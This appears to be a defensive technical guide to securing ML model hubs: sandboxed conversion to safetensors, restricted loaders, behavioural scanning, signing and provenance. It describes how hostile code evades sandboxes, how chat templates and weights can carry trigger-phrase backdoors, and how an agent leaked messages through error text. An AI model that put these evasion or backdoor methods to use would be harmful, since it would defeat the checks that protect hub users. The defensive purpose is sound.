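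Ordinary containers are a weak boundary for hostile code because those on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel may let code escape from any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Small virtual machines designed for short jobs start in well under a second, so a platform can use a new one for each upload. Conversion doesn't need a graphics processor, and leaving it out removes a lot of driver code that an attacker could target.

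ryanvale (2026), in *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式*, a post written after the intrusion, also recommends a read-only system image, which gives an attacker fewer places to leave lasting changes. The post argues that having "a sandbox" settles nothing by itself. The team should be able to say whether it isolates files, processes, the network and identities, and which exceptions remain.

Resource limits should depend on the job. Converting the 2.6 GB checkpoint from the previous section might take 2.6 GB of memory for the original and another 2.6 GB for the copy, so a limit of 8 GB leaves some room. The output should be about as large as the input, so 3 GB of disk space is enough. A time limit of ten minutes is generous.

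The sandbox's output needs care even when the network is off, because data can leave through it. In July 2026 the first flaw leaked secrets through the dataset service's normal replies, and noze reports that the agent could pass messages in error text. Blocking outbound connections would not have stopped either. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox is better protection, because they then can't leak through the output. The trusted program should also accept only files with the expected names, refuse links and oversized files, and treat logs as plain text.

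Hosted inference is harder to isolate because the environment must stay open to many requests and receives customers' prompts. Even without a network connection, a hostile model could store one customer's prompt and include it in a reply to another. Platforms should therefore give each customer a separate environment for any model that can run code. Sharing an environment is more reasonable for a popular model with data-only weights and no custom code.

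### Conversion to a data-only format

The aim of conversion is to do the dangerous loading once, in a sandbox, so that users can load a file that contains no instructions. A safetensors file has three parts: the length of a header, the header itself and the numbers. Suppose a model consists of one tensor named `w`, with two rows and two columns of 32-bit numbers. Its values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The header is this text:

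`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

The text has 57 characters. The safetensors library adds seven spaces so that the header's length is a multiple of eight. The complete file is 88 bytes long:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 64 bytes long (40 in hexadecimal, lowest byte first) |
| 8 to 71 | The text above and seven spaces | `w` is a 2 by 2 tensor of 32-bit numbers and takes up data bytes 0 to 16, not including byte 16 |
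| 72 to 75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 76 to 79 | 00 00 00 40 | 2 |
| 80 to 83 | 00 00 40 40 | 3 |
| 84 to 87 | 00 00 80 40 | 4 |

A reader can check nearly all of this before it touches the numbers:

1. The header fits in the file, since 8 + 64 is less than 88. The library also refuses headers over 100 MB, so a false length can't make it reserve huge amounts of memory.
2. The header is valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, and no name appears twice.
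3. The number type is a known one, and the dimensions are whole numbers that aren't negative.
4. The shape matches the stated range. Four numbers of 4 bytes each take up 16 bytes, and 16 − 0 is also 16. The reader has to do this multiplication in a way that detects numbers too large for the computer's integers.
5. The ranges start at 0, have no gaps or overlaps, and end with the file. Here 8 + 64 + 16 = 88.
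6. The names and shapes fit the architecture in the model's configuration.

The rule about repeated names came up in the 2023 review, where Trail of Bits warned that the format's loose definition of JSON could lead two programs to interpret the same file differently. For example, a header might list `w` twice, once as 2 by 2 and once as 4 by 1. Both shapes take 16 bytes, so the size check accepts either, but one program might keep the first entry and another the last. Rejecting files with repeated names avoids the problem.

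Trail of Bits also found that the library didn't check for exceptional values, such as infinity. To check for them, a platform has to read every number in the file, which takes longer but still doesn't execute anything from the file.

These checks confirm that a safetensors file has the right structure, but not that it contains the same weights as the original. A hostile pickle that has taken over the converter could write arbitrary weights to the file. Repeating the conversion on a second machine doesn't help, because the pickle would do the same thing there.

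A program outside the sandbox can compare the two files instead. The pickle in a PyTorch checkpoint specifies which ZIP member holds each tensor's numbers, and a scanner that simulates the pickle can recover this mapping without calling any of the functions the pickle names. For the tensor `w`, the 16 bytes in the archive should equal the last 16 bytes of the safetensors file. Some legitimate conversions will need extra handling, such as when the converter has to rearrange the numbers of a transposed tensor or when two tensors share one block of numbers in the checkpoint.

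For ordinary checkpoints, the platform can build the safetensors file directly from these members, without ever loading the pickle. This works only if the pickle uses just the few functions that the simulator supports, but typical weights need no others. The platform can reserve the sandboxed loader for checkpoints that use other functions.

The original file remains after conversion. Recent versions of Transformers choose the safetensors file when a repository has both, but other programs may still open the pickle. The platform should keep the pickle's scan result visible and offer the converted copy as the default download.

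### PyTorch's restricted loader

If the worker must load a pickle checkpoint, it should use `torch.load` with `weights_only` turned on. This replaces Python's unpickler with PyTorch's smaller one, which supports only the instructions that checkpoints need. The smaller unpickler checks each imported name against an allowlist of tensor functions, number types and simple containers, and checks again at each call that the function is permitted.

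PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13 but left it off by default until version 2.6, in January 2025. A program can still turn it off or add names to the allowlist. A platform must not let its workers turn it off automatically when a load fails because of an unknown name. Some libraries, such as flair, turn it off in their own code, but setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` keeps it on.

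Other programs that read pickles need their own restrictions. Fickling can enforce its allowlist while a program loads a pickle, and Trail of Bits says doing so requires one line of code.

In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in the restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a file run code even with `weights_only` on. PyTorch's loading function also accepted archives in TorchScript, a format that stores a model's operations together with its weights, and passed them to another loader that the setting didn't restrict. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6 rejects TorchScript archives when the setting is on.

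The flaw exposed even careful programmers who had turned on the setting themselves. A platform therefore has to check the PyTorch version as well as the setting, and a worker should not start with an old version. The flaw is also a reason to run the restricted loader inside the sandbox, where hostile code that gets past the loader has no access to credentials or the network.

### Harm that conversion doesn't prevent

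A data-only format limits what a valid file can do, but the parser that reads it may have bugs. If a parser written in C or C++ uses a size from the header without checking it, it may write past the end of the memory it allocated, and an attacker can sometimes use that to run code. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which prevents most such errors. Trail of Bits found that malformed JSON could make the library crash while writing a file, which is much less serious than code execution. Workers that open data-only files still need resource limits and isolation, though the platform can reuse them more freely than workers that load pickles.

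Conversion also changes only the weights, not the chat template. infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* describes CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in the inference server SGLang that let a template in a model file run commands on the server. Its severity is rated 9.8. The title overstates the flaw's novelty, since the nullifAI pickles were on Hugging Face more than a year earlier. But a platform that had converted every pickle would still have been vulnerable to the template attack. Any service that fills in templates should do so in Jinja's sandbox, on a worker with no secrets.

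Configuration files need similar treatment. In CVE-2026-4372, an entry in a model's configuration was enough to make Transformers run outside code. Workers can reduce this risk by copying only known entries with sensible values into a new configuration.

Custom Python code is the largest remaining risk, and it has no equivalent of safetensors. In the Open-OSS/privacy-filter case, the harmful file was a script, `loader.py`. HiddenLayer warned people who had run it directly or through a Windows batch file, and neither the weight format nor a setting in Transformers would have protected them. A platform can often avoid a model's custom code by using the library's own implementation of the same architecture. If none exists, the code has to stay in a sandbox for as long as the model runs.

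### Watching what a file does

Behavioural scanning means loading a file in a sandbox and recording the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as requests to open a file, start a program or connect to an address. The recorder should run outside the sandbox, or at least outside the process that loads the file, so that hostile code can't switch it off the way HiddenLayer's code switched off the size check.

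Loading weights involves the same few actions each time, which makes unusual ones easy to spot. A PyTorch worker opens the model and its own libraries, reserves memory and perhaps writes one output file. It doesn't need to start a command shell or search for password files. Elastic recommends watching for such actions rather than trusting a process because it belongs to an approved tool. Even a failed attempt is suspicious, so the sandbox can block a connection and still record where the code tried to connect. The platform can also leave a fake access token in the sandbox as a test, because no harmless model needs to read it.

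This method doesn't depend on recognizing a function's name or parsing the file the way the loader does, because an attacker who hides a call from Picklescan still has to make the call. By running models, Ali and Case found malicious files that scanners had missed. The method can also reduce false alarms by showing that a suspicious call did nothing harmful.

A recording of uploaded code running in a sandbox shows only what the code did during that run. Code can wait until the observation ends, check the date, or check for signs that it is in a sandbox. Watching all 6,600 daily uploads for five minutes each would take 550 hours, or about 23 sandboxes running around the clock. Watching each for an hour would take 275 sandboxes, and an attacker could still easily make the code wait for two hours. Setting the sandbox's clock forward defeats a simple timer, but code can also count its own steps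 instead of reading the clock.

Other code acts only in a particular environment or on a particular input. ARTEX's code searched for the folders and settings of what seemed to be one platform, so parts of it would have found nothing to act on in a generic sandbox. Wiz's test model at Hugging Face answered ordinary questions normally and ran commands only when a prompt contained a chosen keyword. A tester who didn't know the keyword would probably never have seen a command run. Blocking the network also hides some behavior, because code that downloads its harmful part later never receives it. The recorder captures the attempted connection but not what would have followed.

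The platform can therefore reject an upload on the strong evidence of a suspicious recording, but it shouldn't relax the sandbox after an uneventful one, which is only weak evidence that the file is safe. For hosted inference, it can keep recording for as long as the model is in use. If a model starts a command shell after three weeks without suspicious activity, the platform can stop that environment, block the file's digest and examine the prompt that triggered the shell.

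## What provenance adds to a clean scan

Nothing in a model file's bytes proves who uploaded them, so even a perfect scanner couldn't have shown that OpenAI had no part in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. For that, a user needs provenance, meaning verifiable information about who produced a file, from what, and whether it has changed since. Different practices supply different parts of it:

| Question | Practice | What the user has to know already |
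|---|---|---|
| Has the model changed? | Digests and pinned revisions | The digest or revision of a version they trust |
| Who published it? | Signatures | The identity that the publisher signs with |
| What did the publisher make it from? | Build attestations and component lists | Which builders and ingredients are acceptable |
| Is this the repository I meant? | Verified publisher accounts | The publisher's real account name |

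Provenance checks compare a model with something the user already knows, so they help most when the user returns to a trusted publisher and least when the user first downloads from an unfamiliar one.

### Digests and pinned revisions

A program that loads a model by name alone gets the newest version. In Transformers, the `revision` setting pins `from_pretrained` to one version. The best value is the full 40-character commit hash, which Git, the Hub's version-control system, computes from a version's files and history. Branch and tag names such as `main` or `v1.0` are less reliable because the repository's owner can move them to different files. If a model's custom code comes from a second repository, that code needs its own pin, set with `code_revision`.

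Pinning would have protected some users of the Mir2k models. Anyone who pinned the version of 24 November kept the original chat template, so their model never printed the command for unpacking the trojan, although the trojan was already at the end of the file on their disk. Anyone who first pinned the model after 26 November got the harmful template. Pinning also blocks fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

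A model can also change after the download. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the copy in a mirror or in the user's cache while the original on the hub stays clean. Later loads run the altered copy without contacting the hub. To catch this, a program has to recompute the digests before each load.

A package's version number doesn't always refer to the same files either, though PyPI has reduced this problem by blocking additions to a release after 14 days. The main objection came from projects that add support for new Python versions to existing releases. PyPI's staff therefore checked the top 15,000 packages and found only 56 that had published a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release. They warn users not to rely on the rule yet, because no interface shows whether a release is closed to new files. Users who have recorded the files' digests don't need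 that information.

The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, which revived the discussion of this rule, also involved a name that can point to different code from one day to the next. Both projects used such a name, which PyPI calls a "mutable reference", to refer to the security scanner Trivy in their automated builds.

### How model signing works

A digest is only as trustworthy as its source, because an attacker who can replace a model can often replace the digest published beside it. A signature ties the digest to a key or identity that the attacker doesn't control.

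The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification defines a common format for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a whole set of files, including the configuration and tokenizer. This is useful for models because a small change to a template can matter as much as a change to the weights.

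Publishers can sign with a private key or a company certificate. They can also use Sigstore, an open-source project that lets people sign with an ordinary online account, so they have no long-lived key to protect. Suppose a laboratory wants to sign a model made up of `config.json`, `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` and `model.safetensors`. With Sigstore, the process goes like this:

1. **List the files.** The signing program goes through the folder and lists all four files. By default it skips Git's own records.
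2. **Hash each file.** It computes a digest for each one. The result is a manifest, a list of file paths and digests.
3. **Establish an identity.** An employee logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and soon expires.
4. **Sign the manifest.** The program signs the list with the new key.
5. **Record the event.** Sigstore enters the signing in a public log to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove them.
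6. **Store the signature.** The program writes the manifest, the signature and the certificate to a separate file, `model.sig`. The model's own files stay as they were.
7. **Verify before loading.** A user gives the verifying program the model, the signature file and the identity they expect. The program checks the signature, the identity and the log entry. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The user's software loads the model only if everything matches.

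Suppose an attacker changes one word of the chat template in `tokenizer_config.json`. The file's digest no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. If the attacker corrects the manifest, the laboratory's signature no longer matches it. The attacker can sign the new manifest with another account, which produces a valid signature with the wrong identity. A program that checked only for a valid signature would accept it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the usual signing software, says that verification has no sensible defaults and that users have to specify the expected identity themselves.

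The identity can also belong to an automated build on a service such as GitHub Actions. The signature then shows which workflow signed the model, but not who started that workflow.

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line program in version 1.0 could report success and exit with a success code even when verification had failed. A script that relied on the exit code could have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but a platform should still test now and then that its verifier rejects an altered model.

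Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list. A platform should leave this option off, because if someone adds a file called `chat_template.jinja` to the laboratory's model, Transformers uses that template instead of the signed one.

### Who signs and who checks

Version 1.1.1 of the signing software came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. Sigstore described version 1.0 as the first stable release, but the package's page still lists it as alpha.

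Some large publishers sign their models. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, adopted model signing in July 2025, and NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes there. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the IBM address that users should expect as the signer of its Granite models. IBM presents the signatures partly as a way to gather feedback, which suggests that it doesn't yet regard them as routine. According to HiddenLayer, Google's Kaggle is also adopting the signing format.

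*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification is still a manual step on the servers that download and run models. The closest thing to an automatic check is Sigstore's model validation operator, an add-on for Kubernetes that verifies a model before the container using it starts. Red Hat includes it in one of its products. But the operator acts only on jobs with a particular label, and other jobs run unchecked.

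Hashing large models is also slow. At 500 MB a second, a one-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes checks at every stage as impractical on ordinary processors and proposes running them on graphics chips. The delay is a problem for a company that starts new servers all day, but much less so for a hub, which has to read each upload several times anyway. The signing software can also divide large files into pieces and hash them separately.

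### Attestations and component lists

An OMS signature covers the finished files but doesn't record how the publisher made them. Other records do, and ralphbean's GitHub proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, points out that publishers can write all of them in the same format for signed statements, in-toto.

| Record | What it contains | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | File digests and the signer's identity | Whether these are the files that the signer had |
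| SLSA build attestation | The builder, its known inputs and the digests of its outputs | Which system produced the file, and from what |
| Bill of materials | Datasets, base models and software packages | Whether the model depends on something that later proves harmful |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security guidelines that the software industry agreed on. Version 1.2 added requirements for how organizations look after source code. The bill of materials for models is part of CycloneDX, an established standard for listing software components.

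The platform's own conversion service is a good place to start with build attestations. When it converts `pytorch_model.bin` to safetensors, it creates a file that the uploader never signed. The platform can publish a signed record with these fields:

- `builder.id` identifies the conversion service.
- `resolvedDependencies` holds the digest of the original checkpoint.
- `subject` holds the digest of the safetensors copy.

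A user can then verify the uploader's signature on the original and the platform's signature on the conversion. The platform should store the converted copy outside the signed folder, because an extra file there would make the uploader's signature fail verification.

GGUF files have the same problem on a larger scale, since many are third-party conversions of someone else's release. They are often quantized, meaning their numbers are stored less precisely to save space, so the original publisher's signature can't match them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". To close this gap, each person who changes a model has to sign the result and record the digest of the version they started from. If one of them doesn't, a user can't trace the model any further back.

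The records can also be incomplete in ways their format doesn't show. Under SLSA, a builder should list the inputs "if known", but doesn't have to list its communication with the build system's own controls and caches. A reader has to trust the builder for the rest. Sigstore has a project that generates these attestations for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. A laboratory that trains on its own cluster would have to write the attestation itself. That attestation is little more than the laboratory's word, though a program can check whether it has been changed.

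### Combining the scan with the signature

A platform that runs both checks on an upload can get four combinations of results:

| | Valid signature from the expected identity | No signature |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean scan** | Release it and show the signer on the model's page | Release it as "publisher not verified", unless this publisher normally signs |
| **Flagged scan** | Hold it, and ask the signer about the finding | Hold or reject it, depending on the finding |

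Clean, unsigned models are presumably the most common kind on a public hub, so holding all of them would block nearly all publishers. But if a publisher signed the last twenty versions of a model and the newest is unsigned, someone may have stolen the account's upload token. The platform should hold that version and contact the publisher through a channel other than the account.

A platform is most likely to make an exception for a flagged model if it has a good signature. Most warnings are false, and a warning about a model that NVIDIA signed is even more likely to be. It makes sense to review such a file first, since many people may be waiting for it and the publisher can probably explain the finding. But releasing it without a review would let anyone who can sign as NVIDIA bypass the scanner. If the reviewer confirms the finding, the platform should check everything else that the same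 identity has signed.

A signature that fails verification is worse than a missing one, and the platform should hold the model even if the scan found nothing. The cause may be innocent. For example, an employee may have corrected the description after signing, which the publisher can fix in a few minutes by signing again.

### Harmful files with valid signatures

The signing program hashes files without examining what they do. ARTEX, the hacking agent that JFrog caught, could have signed its credential-stealing model with any free account that Sigstore accepts, and the signature would have verified against that account.

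The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) accepts that signers may lie. Under its approach, users decide which identities to trust before checking any signatures, and trust an identity less once it has made a false claim. The Coalition argues that users who set their own trust policies can react to attacks more easily, without needing a strong formal system. This approach works well for established companies, which have something to lose if people stop trusting their signatures. It does little against an attacker who opens a new account for each campaign, so a platform shouldn't trust a model from an unknown signer much more than an unsigned one.

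Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker hijacks a maintainer's account. If the attacker has stolen only the upload token, a signature check stops the attack, because the token doesn't allow anyone to sign as the maintainer. If the attacker also controls the Google or GitHub account that the maintainer uses to sign, every identity check passes.

Sigstore advises publishers to watch its public log for their own identity, because an unexpected entry can alert them to the theft. This helps only after the attacker has signed, and only if somebody is watching. An attacker who signs with a stolen private key without using Sigstore leaves no such entry.

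### Reused account names

A model's full name on the Hub combines an account name and a model name. When an organization deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that programs that load the model by name will then fetch the stranger's files.

After an ordinary deletion, those programs fail until someone takes the name, so a developer may notice the problem. The problem is harder to notice if the organization first transferred its models to another account, for instance after a merger. The Hub then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger later registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs load the stranger's model without interruption.

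Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models listed as verified for deployment whose authors' accounts no longer existed on the Hub. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that gave them remote control of the machine that loaded it. Deploying it got them into a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. They removed their test models afterwards and don't report any victims.

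Pinning to a full fingerprint prevents this attack because the stranger's repository doesn't contain the old version, so the load fails. Checking for the original publisher's signature also works. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, and for sensitive systems they suggest keeping a scanned copy of the model in storage the user controls.

Since the problem was reported in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and it blocks their deployment. If the scan checks only for missing accounts, it could miss a name that someone registers again before the next scan. Google could avoid that by recording a permanent account number along with the name. The simplest remedy is for the hub never to give a deleted account's name to anyone else, though this has the minor drawback of leaving some good names unused.

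### Imitations of known publishers

An impostor can also choose a new name that looks legitimate. Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied OpenAI's description and linked to OpenAI's document about the model. The one important difference HiddenLayer found was that the copy told users to download the repository and run a script.

The script first printed the results of an imaginary training run. The function that fetched the malware was named as if it verified a checksum. It got its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository. Pinning the revision would have kept the script from changing, but not the program it downloaded. Digests and signatures protect only the files they list, so a platform should flag code that downloads more code.

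Hugging Face could have noticed other signs. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. Another account had uploaded six repositories 13 days before HiddenLayer's discovery, with a nearly identical script that contacted the same address. A search for that address would have linked those six repositories to this one.

A signature would have helped only those users who knew that OpenAI signed the model and under which identity. A hub can help everyone else by comparing new descriptions with those of verified organizations. Many honest people reuse a description when they convert a model, so copying shouldn't lead to a ban. But the hub can label a page with a copied description "not published by OpenAI" and keep it off the trending list until a reviewer has checked it.

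Automated scans also missed the malicious code in the Qwen2 imitations of autumn 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes Pluto Security's research on 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. Most downloads came from one repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, which contained no model. If users had allowed custom code, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on their graphics processors. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but didn't detect what the Python code did.

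By 28 October that repository had 28,412 downloads. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer machines were mining, at least for long. Nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

Here the account name was enough to identify the imitation, since Alibaba publishes its models under the account Qwen. Pinning would not have helped people who had never used the real model. Within days of the accounts' removal, the attacker had published 19 more repositories, and a copy of the main one was still online on 31 October. Blocking the digests of the original repository's files would have caught that copy if its files were identical.

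### A warning that a program can turn off

Some loading libraries check where a model comes from and ask the user to confirm an unfamiliar source. ONNX has a function that downloads a model and warns the user if the repository isn't official. According to NVD's record of CVE-2026-28500, published in March 2026, setting `silent=True` turned off both the warning and the request for confirmation in versions up to 1.20.1. No corrected version was known at the time, though the record now lists newer builds of Red Hat's OpenShift AI as unaffected.

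The `silent` setting is poorly designed, because a programmer who only wants fewer log messages also loses the check. The programmer does have to turn it on, and its name suggests that it will suppress warnings. The attack without any interaction mentioned in the description also depends on another flaw that lets the model read other files. Many models load on servers, where nobody is present to answer a question. A loader should refuse any source that isn't on the user's list of approved publishers, regardless of its message settings.

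### Behaviour trained into the weights

A signed safetensors model trained to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase can pass both a scan and a signature check. The scanner finds a valid header followed by numbers, and the signature check confirms that the numbers haven't changed since the model was signed. Both results are correct, but neither check tests how the model responds to the phrase.

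Training records can help with part of this if they include the settings and the digests of the base model, datasets and training code. If somebody later discovers that a dataset contains planted examples, a hub can use these records to find every model trained on it. For a small model, an independent team can repeat the training and compare how the two versions behave. The weights will rarely match exactly, because training on graphics processors involves small random differences, so a mismatch in the weights isn't evidence of tampering.

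A dataset's digest doesn't show that the data is harmless. Suppose a dataset of one million examples contains 250 planted ones, and a reviewer reads 1,000 chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one planted example is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. Even then, the reviewer might not recognize it, because a single piece of insecure code looks like an ordinary mistake.

A provenance record can also be incomplete. A publisher can train a model honestly, document that training in full, and then add another round of training without recording it. This is harder if an independent build service writes the record and signs the finished files, but few publishers of large models train them on such a service. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OMS signatures might later include details such as training data sources. Signing those details would make later changes detectable but would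 not make the details more likely to be true, so a hub should label them as the publisher's own statement.

When a model misbehaves on a particular phrase, a reviewer should read the chat template, which is short enough to read in full, before suspecting the weights. Düzgün cites research by Fogel and colleagues, who tested hidden template instructions on 18 models and four inference programs. Some of these instructions stayed inactive until a trigger phrase appeared. If the template contains nothing unusual, the reviewer can at least use the training records to identify which datasets to search for the phrase.
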